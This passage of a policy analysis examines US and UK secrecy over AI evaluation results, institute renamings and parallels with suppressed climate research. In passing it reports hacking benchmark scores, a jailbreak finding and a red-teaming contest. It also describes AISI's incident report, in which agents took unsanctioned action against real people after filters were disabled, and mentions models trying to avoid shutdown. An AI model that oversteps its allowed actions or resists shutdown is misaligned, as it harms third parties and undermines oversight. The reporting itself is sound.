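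Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built ExploitBench from 41 security flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model receives a flaw and tries to turn it into a working attack, earning credit for each stage it reaches. The last stage is running code of its choice on the target machine. Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent, compared with 24.4 percent for GLM-5.2 and an average of 76.2 percent for the top American models. Shen (2026) describes the American models as "unnamed" in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. Kimi K3 never reached the last stage, while the American models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

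The other test, called The Last Ones, is a simulated company network with about 20 computers. An attacker has to complete 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten attempts, Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average and finished once. GLM-5.2 averaged 11 steps, and the leading American models averaged 28.5. The network had no defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty, so a real company would often be harder to attack.

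The testers ran the American models without their safeguards. Kimi K3 kept its safeguards, but they didn't stop it from attempting attacks. The scores therefore compare the models' abilities, not what a criminal with an ordinary account could achieve. That criminal would run into the American safeguards but could use nearly all of Kimi K3's ability, so the practical gap is smaller than the gap in scores. The results were also preliminary, and Kimi K3's overall rating is less certain than the other models' because it came from ExploitBench alone.

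Officials would have withheld this report if their only concern had been to avoid helping attackers. The report disclosed that a model would attempt cyberattacks on request, four days before the model was due to become permanently available for anyone to download. Officials may have decided that the warning would help defenders more than attackers. That judgment is reasonable, but it would also justify publishing a good deal about American models.

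Security doesn't explain the missing names very well either. The AI Security Institute names American models in its results on the same simulated network, reporting that a version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview finished it in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. An attacker could read those results on the British institute's page. The center may have left out the names because its agreements with the companies prevent it from naming their models, because it wanted to avoid an official ranking of American firms, or because an unnamed average was the most it could publish about American models while the halt was in force. Only the last explanation would connect the missing names to the White House, and only through the halt, whose motive is still disputed.

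### The missing propaganda scores

Officials would have even more trouble using security to justify silence about propaganda in Chinese models. Counting how often a chatbot repeats Beijing's official positions does not help an attacker, and anyone who downloads the model can repeat the count. In the August letter, Representative Ro Khanna criticized the center for "its refusal to publish findings" on this subject (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026).

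Government officials have run such tests before without announcing them. The Standard's *US scrutinizes Chinese AI for ideological bias memo shows* describes a memo, obtained by Reuters, about tests of Alibaba's Qwen 3 and DeepSeek's R1. The testers scored each model on whether it engaged with a question and how closely its answer matched Beijing's talking points. They found more signs of censorship in each new version of the models.

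But "refusal" is accurate only if the center had findings to publish, and it may not have run the tests. Khanna relied on press accounts for his claim that the center had stopped publishing such results. In the four questions that end his letter, he asks whether the center will test future Chinese models for propaganda, but not whether it had tested Kimi K3. The answer would have shown whether officials withheld a finding or nobody made one.

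### The unpublished framework

Rules for testing models are less dangerous than the results of the tests. Yet the White House has withheld its voluntary framework, which sets out how companies give the government early access, from everyone outside the process. On August 3 a White House official told reporters that the framework was complete but wouldn't describe it. The official said that things being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone," according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The June order classifies the hacking benchmark and the threshold but not the framework. It also doesn't require anyone to publish the framework, as Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) notes.

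Some of the framework's contents leaked the next day, after officials went through it with companies. People briefed on the meetings told Axios that it covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" abilities that pose a "national security risk," but doesn't clearly define either term. The government would keep the models in high-security environments and log everyone who used them. Various officials, rather than a single office, would carry out the reviews. Knowing exactly where the government stores the models might help a thief, but little else in this list would help an attacker. The unclear definitions could embarrass the people who wrote them, so officials may have had a motive for secrecy unrelated to security.

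The White House decided not to publicly release an AI model evaluation framework. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called the decision "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, found it unclear whether officials were worried about national security, wanted to avoid comments from outside experts, or had some other reason.

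Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework on August 7 and sued four agencies on September 1. Its *Complaint* (2026) states that the request excludes classified information, including the classified benchmarks and thresholds, and argues that the secrecy makes AI less safe. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI and outside evaluators published detailed accounts of the attack within about six weeks. But the people working on fixes can't find out whether the government's review tests for the same kind of failure.

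The lawsuit has produced very little information. In mid-September the government released 132 pages, almost all of them redacted. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, learned little from them beyond the involvement of science adviser Michael Kratsios and Ethan Klein, the US chief technology officer. On October 30, the Office of the National Cyber Director refused to release any of the 30 records it had found on the framework. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the refusal came despite an agreement the two sides had reached in September.

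The government did have to list what it was withholding. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the list, which covers 60 pages:

- The framework itself is seven pages long and dated July 31. The government's reasons for withholding it include national security.
- A seven-page draft of an executive order on AI security, dated May 24, includes discussion between government lawyers and the cyber director's office. The government considers it privileged.
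- The other 28 records, totaling 46 pages, are messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could have a model early. The government withheld them partly because the names come from companies' confidential customer lists.

The White House has argued that parts of the evaluation process legitimately need secrecy, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations*. The partner names are a good example, because a list of organizations with early access to a powerful hacking model would show thieves where to look for it. Keeping legal advice confidential is also routine, whatever the subject.

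Withholding the seven-page framework is harder to defend. The national security exemption protects only properly classified information, but in August an official discussed the framework as though it were unclassified. Government lawyers now argue that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security," which is close to the standard for top secret information. Yet officials had gone over the framework with staff from Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and smaller companies. Those employees may have had clearances or seen a less sensitive version, or the official may have spoken imprecisely.

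The government may also have classified the framework after Protect Democracy asked for it. Obama's order allows this, but only one document at a time and only if a senior official personally takes part or directs it. A judge could therefore ask who classified the seven pages and when. No court seems to have ruled on the refusal yet.

### What Britain publishes

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests many of the same models and publishes more about them. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* summarizes two years of testing for the public. In July 2026, AISI also published a comparison of open-weight and closed models' hacking abilities. It estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Attackers would want roughly this information to know when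 free tools will catch up, but AISI evidently thought defenders needed it more.

The institute has even published a report on a failure of its own. On July 28, its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems during a hacking test of AI agents. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) discloses that some of the agents had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations." The institute had given the agents open internet access and switched off some safety filters.

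The institute identified 19 such events. Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible for 17, according to Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried*, and OpenAI confirmed that its GPT-5.6 Sol was involved in the other two. The report embarrassed the institute and two companies whose cooperation it needs. The institute may have expected the people affected to find out anyway, but it published a full technical report when a short apology would have been easier.

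Britain publishes scores for how well named American models hack. Publishing a score is as dangerous in London as in Washington, so British practice counts against any claim that the public can't safely see such scores. But it doesn't show that the US government could safely publish everything it has. The NSA's classified tests may use unpatched weaknesses in real systems, and Britain also withholds an unknown amount.

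### Secrecy in climate science

Climate researchers have also dealt with intelligence agencies, mostly because of the instruments that collected their data. In the early 1990s, with encouragement from Al Gore, the CIA gave security clearances to several dozen environmental scientists and let them search its archives for useful measurements. The group became known as MEDEA. American spy satellites had photographed the Earth since 1960, and Navy submarines had measured Arctic ice from below. These records were classified because a sharp photograph shows how good the camera is and a submarine's measurements show where it has been, not because the ice itself was secret.

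The government released much of this material without giving away the secrets. In 1995 President Clinton ordered the release of more than 860,000 images from obsolete early satellites. For newer satellites, officials prepared versions of Arctic images with the detail reduced to about one meter, and published a set in 2009 after a National Research Council committee recommended it. Scientists could study the melting ice without learning how much detail the cameras could capture. An AI evaluator can similarly publish a score without describing the attack used to get it.

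MEDEA lapsed in the early 2000s, resumed later in the decade, and closed in 2015. While it was active, scientists from outside the intelligence agencies could see the secret originals and argue for releasing more. The AI framework may have no equivalent. In an August letter, five Democratic senators asked the administration whether independent experts could take part in the classified benchmarking, according to the Office of Senator Schiff (2026).

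Rod Schoonover's experience in 2019 was much closer to suppression. The House Intelligence Committee had invited Schoonover, a senior analyst in the State Department's intelligence bureau, to testify about climate change as a threat to national security. He spoke at the hearing, but the White House refused to let him submit his written statement. He had written it for a public session, so secrecy was no reason to block it. The New York Times obtained a draft with comments from the National Security Council staff, who objected to the science itself and complained of "climate-alarm propaganda." Schoonover left the government the following month.

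Because Schoonover worked for an intelligence bureau, officials could have tried to cite security to conceal their objections, but they wrote them in the margins of the draft, which someone leaked. AI evaluators may not get similar evidence. If officials classify a report before they argue about its contents, their comments are probably classified too, and whoever leaks them could face prosecution.

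### Signs of a pretext

An outsider who can't read a withheld finding can still check how officials withhold it, including whether a named person made the decision. Classification rules require a name so that Congress has someone to question. No signed order for the June halt is public. The five senators also asked which agencies and officials evaluate a model's risks and decide what to do about them. Knowing who made the decision is less reassuring when the office that shapes AI policy also decides what the testers may publish.

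A time limit is useful because it lets people check the national security claim later. In June, the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models, citing a national security concern it didn't disclose. According to the senators' letter, the concern was "later described as a narrow jailbreak finding," meaning a limited way around a model's safeguards. That may still have justified acting quickly, but the public can now argue about whether the response was proportionate. For an AI finding, the limit could be the day the company fixes the weakness, or a fixed number of months if it never does. A pause that lasts until agencies finish carrying out an order has no such limit.

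Honest officials can also usually publish a summary. The senators asked for an unclassified answer with a classified annex if necessary, and the same format would suit most evaluations. The public part could name the model, give the date and type of test, and state the broad result, and the annex could contain the methods. Officials who won't publish this summary should be able to explain why releasing the broad result would be dangerous.

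These signs are more informative when present than when missing. Officials often keep too much secret without any political motive, because they rarely lose their jobs over an unnecessary secret but might over a harmful disclosure. An official with something to hide can still sign a form, pick a date and approve a bland summary.

Consistency is harder to fake, because it means publishing unwelcome findings on the same terms as welcome ones. Outsiders can test it by comparing findings that are about equally dangerous to publish but embarrass different people. In July the center named the Chinese models but not the American ones, even though Britain was publishing American models' scores on the same test by name. Anthropic was also free to publicize the center's praise for its safeguards. That praise isn't directly comparable to a report of weak safeguards, because attackers would learn from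 such a report where to try. A better comparison would be a report of a weakness that Anthropic had already fixed. If officials blocked that report but allowed the praise, they would struggle to justify the decision on national security grounds.

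## Whether the renamings silenced experts or changed their remit

Renaming an office gives a government a convenient time to change what the experts there study. Britain and the United States both renamed their AI institutes in 2025 and redescribed the work at the same time. Some critics saw the British change as a retreat from awkward subjects, but Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, promised that the work "won't change."

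### What each announcement changed

Kyle announced at the Munich Security Conference on February 14, 2025, that Britain's AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The UK government said in its press release that the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech." The institute kept its work on weapons and cyberattacks and gained a criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office on problems such as AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. It would also assess frontier models with the defense ministry's science laboratory.

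The American change followed on June 3, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025). The center would stay inside NIST, make voluntary agreements with developers and focus its tests on "demonstrable risks," such as cyberattacks. Lutnick also wanted it to compare American and foreign models and to "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments."

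His list of tasks leaves out marking AI-generated content as such. Elizabeth Kelly, the center's first director, had made that a focus in March 2024, according to Nextgov.

Two related groups have since also dropped the word "safety". Members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, whose first meeting the United States hosted in November 2024, renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025. In May 2026, NIST renamed the AI Safety Institute Consortium, through which outside organizations take part in its research, as the NIST AI Consortium.

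The US center's latest name comes from *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), the executive order President Trump signed on September 29. The order covers agencies' letters, websites, reports and policy documents, but it defines "Super Intelligence" as what US law already defines as artificial intelligence, as Giella explains. Stanciuc (2026) adds in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* that existing rules, contracts and grants are exempt. Science adviser Michael Kratsios had 60 days to draft a new definition for Congress, and no draft seems to be public yet.

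| Body and date | Dropped | Kept | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK institute, February 2025 | "Safety" in the name; bias and freedom of speech as subjects | Work on weapons, cyberattacks and dangers from the models themselves | Criminal misuse team; a clearer link to defense scientists |
| US center, June 2025 | "Safety" in the name; marking AI-generated content | Place within NIST; voluntary agreements; security tests | Comparisons with foreign models; opposition to foreign regulation |
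| International network, December 2025 | "Safety" in the name | Cooperation on testing | "Measurement" and "science" in the name |
| NIST consortium, May 2026 | "Safety" in the name | Research with outside organizations | Promotion of American AI |
| US center, autumn 2026 | "AI" in the name | Legal meaning of the term; focus on "demonstrable risks" | "Super Intelligence" in the name |

### The March 2025 agreement

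Three months before Lutnick's announcement, news outlets reported that NIST had told its research partners to stop using the term "AI safety." Some reports overstate the instruction. Biometric Update's *As Trump's AI deregulation, job cuts sink in, industry gets spooked* reports that NIST instructed scientists to remove all references to "AI safety," "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from their objectives, which sounds like a ban on the words.

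Wired's original report describes something narrower. NIST sent consortium members a new version of their joint research agreement. According to EMEA Tribune's *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove ‘Ideological Bias’*, which reprints Wired's story, NIST deleted the three terms from the skills it expects of members. It also cut passages on tools for tracing content's origin and labeling synthetic content. So NIST edited its own document, and nobody seems to have told a university to remove the words from its papers.

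NIST also asked members to give priority to "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness," a request that may matter more than the deletions. *AI Bias is Not Ideological. It’s Science* (Smith, 2025) connects the phrase with a January 2025 executive order that called for AI systems free of "ideological bias or engineered social agendas." The earlier agreement had encouraged work on models that discriminate by gender, race, age or wealth. A researcher who finds that a model recommends lower salaries to women might reasonably wonder whether NIST would now regard that finding as evidence of bias or as ideology.

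An agreement like this doesn't silence members, who can still study fairness with their own money and publish the results. But they can tell from it which proposals the government is likely to welcome. Whitford (2025), in *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics*, wrote in April that the directive had begun to reach government scientists as well as their partners, and that it raised questions about how NIST would study powerful AI systems.

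### Research on bias before and after

Kyle's promise that the work wouldn't change is hard to reconcile with his removal of bias from the institute's remit, unless the institute had never really studied bias. He made a similar argument in a written statement to Parliament ten days after Munich, saying the new name better reflected the priorities the team had "always focussed on."

The institute's history doesn't quite support Kyle. Rishi Sunak, who founded it as prime minister, had said it would explore "all the risks from social harms like bias and misinformation" up to the most extreme, according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. In early 2024 the institute published a test that found a language model's career advice depended on the user's class and sex. This was one case study among several, and most of the institute's early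 work was on weapons, hacking and safeguards. Kyle was right about the main emphasis, but he did remove part of the work. The institute doesn't seem to have published a comparable test since.

In a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) said that other parts of his department were dealing with bias, and gave the Fairness Innovation Challenge as an example. The previous government had launched this competition in October 2023, offering companies up to £400,000, about 0.6 percent of the £66 million the institute receives each year. The winners also lacked the institute's access to unreleased models, so they could find out that a new model was unfair to some of its users only after the public had begun using it.

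The institute did keep studying other effects on society. Its researchers helped write a study, published in Science in December 2025, in which almost 77,000 people in Britain talked with AI models about political issues. The methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. A government determined to keep its testers away from politics would be very unlikely to have let them publish this study.

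On the American side, the word "bias" survived in the name of one of the six task groups listed in ANSI's *NIST Expands and Renames Its AI Consortium* (2026), Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations. The name comes from a program at IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. ExecutiveGov reports that NIST intends one group's work, apparently this one's, to support the use of language models for intelligence analysis. An analyst needs to know whether a model slants its summaries, but that is a different problem from whether a model treats job applicants fairly.

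The US center has counted how often Chinese models repeat Beijing's talking points, which is also research on bias. It doesn't seem to have published similar measurements of American models' political leanings, even though "ideological bias" was supposed to be a priority.

The consortium may have done little work on any of these subjects. NIST expected its activities to "resume in earnest" in August 2026, more than two years after they began and almost a year and a half after the new agreement went out. That wording suggests the work had slowed or stopped in between. If so, a long interruption would have ended more fairness research than the removal of a phrase from a list of skills would have.

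### Research on loss of control

When the British government renamed the institute, Kyle specifically kept the danger that people might lose control of advanced AI in its remit. He wrote that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them, and that the government must not ignore this. If the renaming had been meant to steer the institute away from alarming subjects, this would have been an obvious one to drop, because it is less certain than a cyberattack and harder to describe as an ordinary security problem.

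The institute's later work bears him out. Within two years of dropping "safety" from its name, it was spending more on safety and discussing it more openly. In July 2025 it announced the Alignment Project, a fund of about £15 million for research on making AI systems reliably do what people intend. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers abilities a model would need to copy itself onto other computers. In November 2026 its directors warned the prime minister about the limits of current safety methods.

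This comparison is harder to make for the US center, which had published little on loss of control before June 2025. In late 2024 it had tested whether leading models could help develop AI, which worries researchers because a model with that ability could improve its successors. The Trump administration did not entirely oppose work on the subject, since its AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended a research program on understanding and controlling AI systems, with the center as a partner.

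The center also kept working on security after its name changed. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a contest in which participants developed attacks on AI models, with the security company Gray Swan and the UK institute among the partners. But since the publication halt of June 2026, outsiders have had trouble telling whether the center has stopped studying a subject or is keeping its results inside the government.

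### A way to protect the work?

Some people who wanted the government to test AI welcomed the American announcement. MacKenzie, writing for Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that supports AI safeguards, described it in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* as the continuation of the institute's "core mission" under a new name. MacKenzie credited support from both parties and from industry.

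A new name could plausibly have protected the center. Vice President JD Vance had told a Paris summit in February 2025 that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. An office with "safety" in its title was an easy target for budget cuts. A center for standards and innovation could run much the same tests and describe them in terms the administration liked. The center already had a security mission, having led a national security testing task force since November 2024, before Trump returned to office.

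Using the new name as camouflage would explain why so much of the work continued. No official seems to have described it that way, but doing so would have defeated the purpose. The protection did not last, because the White House halted the center's public reports a year after it began using the name.

Britain's institute was in less danger, because the government that renamed it also funded it generously. But Kyle may have been thinking of Washington too. He spoke in Munich on the day Vance used the same conference to accuse European governments, including Britain's, of retreating from free speech. Earlier that week Britain had joined the United States in refusing to sign an international agreement on AI. Promising that the institute wouldn't police speech would have reassured American officials, though Kyle himself said the change reflected "public expectations of an organisation like the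 Institute."

### Choosing priorities

Carvao (2025), writing at the Harvard Kennedy School, rejected the idea that the American change was "bureaucratic housekeeping." He described a shift from reducing long-term risks and being accountable to the public toward innovation, speed and global competition. He also called the language of Lutnick's announcement "somewhat contradictory," since it promised both to hold AI systems to national security standards and to free innovators from them.

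An elected government can decide that a team of about 30 people should look for biological weapons risks before it looks for unfair career advice. Kyle announced this decision publicly, so voters could read which subjects he had removed, and critics could object the same day.

Critics objected publicly to the narrower remit. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute told The Independent he was "deeply concerned" that the government had explicitly cut bias out of the AI Security Institute's scope, and doubted that it had another plan for dealing with bias. Andrew Dudfield of Full Fact, a fact-checking charity, called the change "another disappointing downgrade of ethical considerations." Both were criticizing a policy choice, and neither accused ministers of suppressing a result.

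Still, a government can have a selfish reason for its priorities. Birtwistle pointed to scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain. In the Dutch case, the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of benefit fraud, using software that treated foreign nationality as a sign of risk. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021. Ministers who want to use AI in public services might prefer not to learn that it treats some citizens unfairly. But the institute probably wouldn't have caught a case like the Dutch one, because it tests general-purpose models before release, not the systems officials later build with them.

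### A signal to staff

Staff may draw conclusions from a new remit that are not written in it. In the United States, the passage most likely to have this effect is the one on foreign regulation, because the center is supposed to argue against stricter rules abroad. If the center finds that an American model gives dangerous help with a pathogen, European regulators could cite that result as a reason for such rules. The testers can see this conflict even if nobody orders them to soften the report. NASA's climate scientists had no comparable duty to defend the oil industry abroad.

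"Demonstrable risks" is more ambiguous. A tester can demonstrate today that a model sometimes tries to avoid being shut down, but the main danger may come from more capable models that don't exist yet. A manager could accept a project studying this behavior because it is measurable, or refuse it because the harm is hypothetical. Lutnick's examples follow the words "such as," so they don't rule the project out, but a cautious employee may propose another hacking test instead.

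In the British case, the AI Now Institute, a research organization critical of the AI industry, worried more about lenient testing than about forbidden subjects. Its chief AI scientist, Khlaaf (2025), warned that superficial scrutiny "under the banner of security" could lead to the approval of military uses of AI before the systems were ready. She wanted evaluations insulated from industry partnerships, and Kyle had announced one with Anthropic in the same press release as the new name.

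It is somewhat reassuring that the institute has since found weaknesses in Anthropic's and OpenAI's models and published an embarrassing account of how some of them behaved during its tests. But Khlaaf was mainly concerned about defense, where the government would have the best excuse for keeping the results secret.

### The study that NIST never published

The best evidence that someone at NIST avoided an unwelcome finding predates all of the renamings. In the fall of 2024, NIST invited outside researchers to attack several AI systems and record how they failed. The participants wrote a report, but the agency never released it. One participant confirmed this in *unofficial publication* (2025), a post on a Williams College website, and invited readers to "draw your own conclusions" from the date, January 2025.

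Several people familiar with the matter told Wired that the agency withheld the findings to avoid conflict with the incoming Trump administration, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*. A former NIST employee compared this to earlier political suppression of climate change and tobacco research. The Commerce Department and NIST declined to comment.

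If these sources are right, this was suppression in the narrow sense, which no one has shown to be true of the publication halt. But the sources who described the motive are anonymous, and the participant who wrote publicly about the report only hinted at a motive. The former employee also said it had been "very difficult" to publish similar studies under President Biden, so some of the agency's caution must have had other causes.

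The timing fits poorly with a political order, since the new administration had barely taken office, if it had at all. Nobody has produced an instruction from it either. NIST's managers may have guessed what the new officials would dislike. They may also have guessed wrong, because six months later the administration's AI Action Plan called for the same kind of testing. Experts who censor themselves can therefore hide results that their political superiors would have accepted, and a vaguely worded announcement gives them more to guess about.

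### Forbidden words in climate agencies

Climate scientists have also received lists of words to avoid. In 2017 an official at the Natural Resources Conservation Service, an Agriculture Department agency that helps farmers protect their land, advised colleagues to write "weather extremes" instead of "climate change." She assured them that the modeling would not change, only how they talked about it. In September 2025, Politico reported that an Energy Department office had told staff to avoid terms including "climate change," "emissions" and "decarbonization."

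The Agriculture Department case resembles Kyle's promise. Soil scientists could go on studying how to store carbon in farmland as long as they called it something else. But a farmer who searched the agency's website for advice on climate change might not find their work, and Congress might not realize it was paying for that work.

In other climate offices, the government objected to the subject itself and dropped both the words and the research. The Trump administration's attitude to AI is almost the reverse, since it wants American companies to build more AI and sell it around the world. "AI safety" became an awkward phrase because it implies that the product might be dangerous, but the administration still wanted tests for that danger, at least when it could call them security tests.

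According to The Decoder, the AI Action Plan requires NIST to revise its framework for managing AI risks and remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. These deletions go further than renaming an office, because companies use the framework to decide which risks to check for. A company that follows the revised version may never measure its model's effects on the climate, in which case officials would have no findings to suppress.

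### The order to say "Super Intelligence"

Trump's September 2026 order has more to do with public relations than with the center's findings. In *Trump and CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding*, Lawler (2026) attributes the new label to worries in Washington and Silicon Valley that a public backlash against AI and data centers would slow the industry. Trump complained that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. In a YouGov poll that week, 53 percent preferred "artificial intelligence" and 9 percent preferred "super intelligence."

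Agencies moved quickly anyway. By the next day, NIST had retitled its main AI page *Super intelligence* (2017), although the page still linked to the "AI Risk Management Framework." *We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself* (Dinner, 2026) uses internal documents and meeting recordings to show that senior NASA officials pushed for faster changes while employees raised concerns. According to Giella, Trump later called people who still say "artificial intelligence" "the enemy." Civil servants who read that might well become careful about the substance of what they say as well as the terms they use.

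The new term also creates a practical problem for evaluators. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for AI that surpasses people at almost everything. The order applies "Super Intelligence" to everything in the existing legal definition of AI, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions toward goals that people set, including spam filters. If the center's staff wanted to warn that a model was approaching superintelligence in the usual sense, they would have to explain that they weren't using their own agency's definition.

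Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, expects Congress to keep the phrase for models close to that higher standard, but federal evaluators can't keep it in their reports. The effect is a little like Philip Cooney's edits, because a vaguer word makes a warning easier to miss. But Cooney edited particular sentences in particular reports, while Trump's order applies to every agency and every finding, good or bad. The center doesn't seem to have published an evaluation since the order, so outsiders can't yet see what difference it makes.

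### What staff and records could show

Comparing lists of the center's projects from May 2025 and a year later would reveal more than the names do. If most of the same projects appeared on both, perhaps with "safety" changed to "security," the new name had protected the work. If some had disappeared, investigators could look for a written decision and for signs that another office had taken them over, as Kyle said had happened with work on bias in Britain. A dated memo ranking subjects by danger and cost would be evidence that officials were setting priorities.

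Self-censorship would be harder to trace because there might be no order to find, only proposals that became blander after March 2025 or finished drafts that managers never passed on. The unpublished NIST study became known because outside researchers had taken part and could talk about it. A study done entirely by government employees might have stayed hidden.

That makes testimony from former staff especially valuable. The two former officials who spoke to the Associated Press in November described the White House's influence over the center, but the article does not mention either of them having to abandon a subject. A congressional committee could ask them and other former staff what they proposed to study after the center's name changed, which proposals their managers rejected, and what reasons the managers gave.

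## Whether findings can be suppressed without a scientific consensus

A government accused of hiding a finding can reply that the experts never agreed on it. The US government used this defense in 2003, after the White House edited the climate section of an EPA report and the agency dropped it. Christine Whitman, who ran the EPA, said that as the report went through review "there was less consensus on the science." The historian Naomi Oreskes opened a December 2004 essay in *Science* by quoting Whitman, then checked whether climate scientists were divided.

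Climate scientists were not divided when Whitman used disagreement as her excuse for leaving out climate findings, but AI experts are divided about the risk of catastrophe. An official who gave the same excuse today for dropping a prediction of catastrophe would have a much better case than Whitman did. If the official had dropped a test result instead, the excuse would be no better than hers.

### Counting agreement among climate scientists

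Oreskes read the abstracts of 928 papers published in scientific journals between 1993 and 2003. Her essay originally gave the search term as "climate change," but *Corrections and Clarifications* (2005) noted a few weeks later that she had used the narrower "global climate change." She judged that 75 percent of the papers accepted, openly or by implication, that human activity was causing most of the recent warming, and that none disagreed. The other 25 percent dealt with research methods or ancient climates and took no position.

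The famous figure of 97 percent comes from a larger study, *Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming in the scientific literature* (Cook and colleagues, 2013), which covered 11,944 abstracts from 1991 to 2011. Two volunteers rated each abstract without seeing who wrote it, and a third person settled any disagreement that remained after they compared notes.

| Position on human-caused warming | Abstracts | Share of all abstracts |
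|---|---|---|
| Endorsed it | 3,896 | 32.6% |
| Took no position | 7,930 | 66.4% |
| Rejected it | 78 | 0.7% |
| Called the cause uncertain | 40 | 0.3% |

The headline figure leaves out the 7,930 abstracts that took no position:

3,896 / (3,896 + 78 + 40) = 3,896 / 4,014 = 97.1%.

It therefore describes agreement among papers that took a position, not among all papers. Leaving out the rest is reasonable, because a biologist writing about how warmer seas affect fish has little reason to say what is warming the seas. The researchers also asked authors to rate their own papers based on the full text. The authors rated only about 36 percent of those papers as taking no position, and 97.2 percent of the others as endorsing human-caused warming. But just 14 percent of the authors contacted replied, and they may not have been typical.

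*Comment on 'Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming'* (2016) objected that the study hadn't tested whether some raters were systematically more generous than others and hadn't accounted for many abstracts. The comment still held that clearing up these problems would establish the study as the best estimate of the consensus.

Lynas, Houlton and Perry (2021), in *Greater than 99% consensus on human caused climate change*, repeated the exercise for papers published since 2012. They drew 3,000 at random from 88,125, discarded 282 that weren't about climate science, and found four skeptical papers among the remaining 2,718. Counting every paper that doesn't object as agreeing gives 99.85 percent agreement. Cook's stricter method, which leaves out papers without a position, gives 99.53 percent.

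These studies measured agreement only on whether people are causing the warming, not on whether climate change would destroy civilization. Climate scientists would disagree about that too, so comparing their answers on the cause of warming with AI researchers' answers about human extinction makes the two fields look more different than they are.

### How agreement exposes an altered report

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) turns broad agreement into specific sentences. Its scientists write long chapters and a short summary for policymakers. According to an IPCC (2024) fact sheet, governments then discuss the summary line by line, in consultation with the scientists, until the participating countries agree on it. Governments discuss the synthesis report, which combines several reports, section by section, and accept the underlying chapters without such discussion.

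Politicians therefore have an official say in the summary, but the authors are there to object if a change contradicts the chapters, and readers can compare the two afterwards. The summaries have generally grown during government review and approval, by between 17 and 53 percent in recent assessments, so governments evidently do more than delete sentences they dislike. Under IPCC (2024) procedures, lead authors stay responsible for the final text of their chapters. If they still have significant scientific differences, review editors must ensure that an annex describes them.

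When scientists have agreed on a text, outsiders can recognize a sentence in a government report that departs from it. In April 2003, EPA staff warned in a memo that the White House's changes had left their climate section out of line with the scientific consensus. They could judge this without knowing why anyone had made the changes.

An odd sentence or a missing finding is evidence of interference because honest experts would rarely have written the sentence or left out the finding. When experts disagree widely, an honest one could easily have written the sentence, so outsiders can infer much less from it.

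Outsiders need a scientific consensus to recognize suppression only when they can't see the original draft. A reader who knows nothing about the Arctic can see that Philip Cooney changed "will" to "may." That sentence was a prediction, as were several others he weakened, so predictions can be suppressed too.

### How far apart AI experts are

For years the usual evidence on AI researchers' opinions was an October 2023 survey by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports the survey's results from 2,778 people who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. One question asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species." The 1,321 people who answered that version of the question gave a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent, according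 to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Their answers ranged from 0 to 100 percent, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026).

Some researchers distrusted the survey itself. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American society for AI research, declined to take part because he thought many of the questions were written from the perspective of people who already expected doom, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*.

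The newer surveys cover more specific outcomes. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) consulted 272 experts over three rounds in late 2025 for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. Between rounds, the experts saw one another's anonymous reasoning and could change their answers. Each expert rated only the risks they knew about from a list of 24. On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if nobody took extra precautions.

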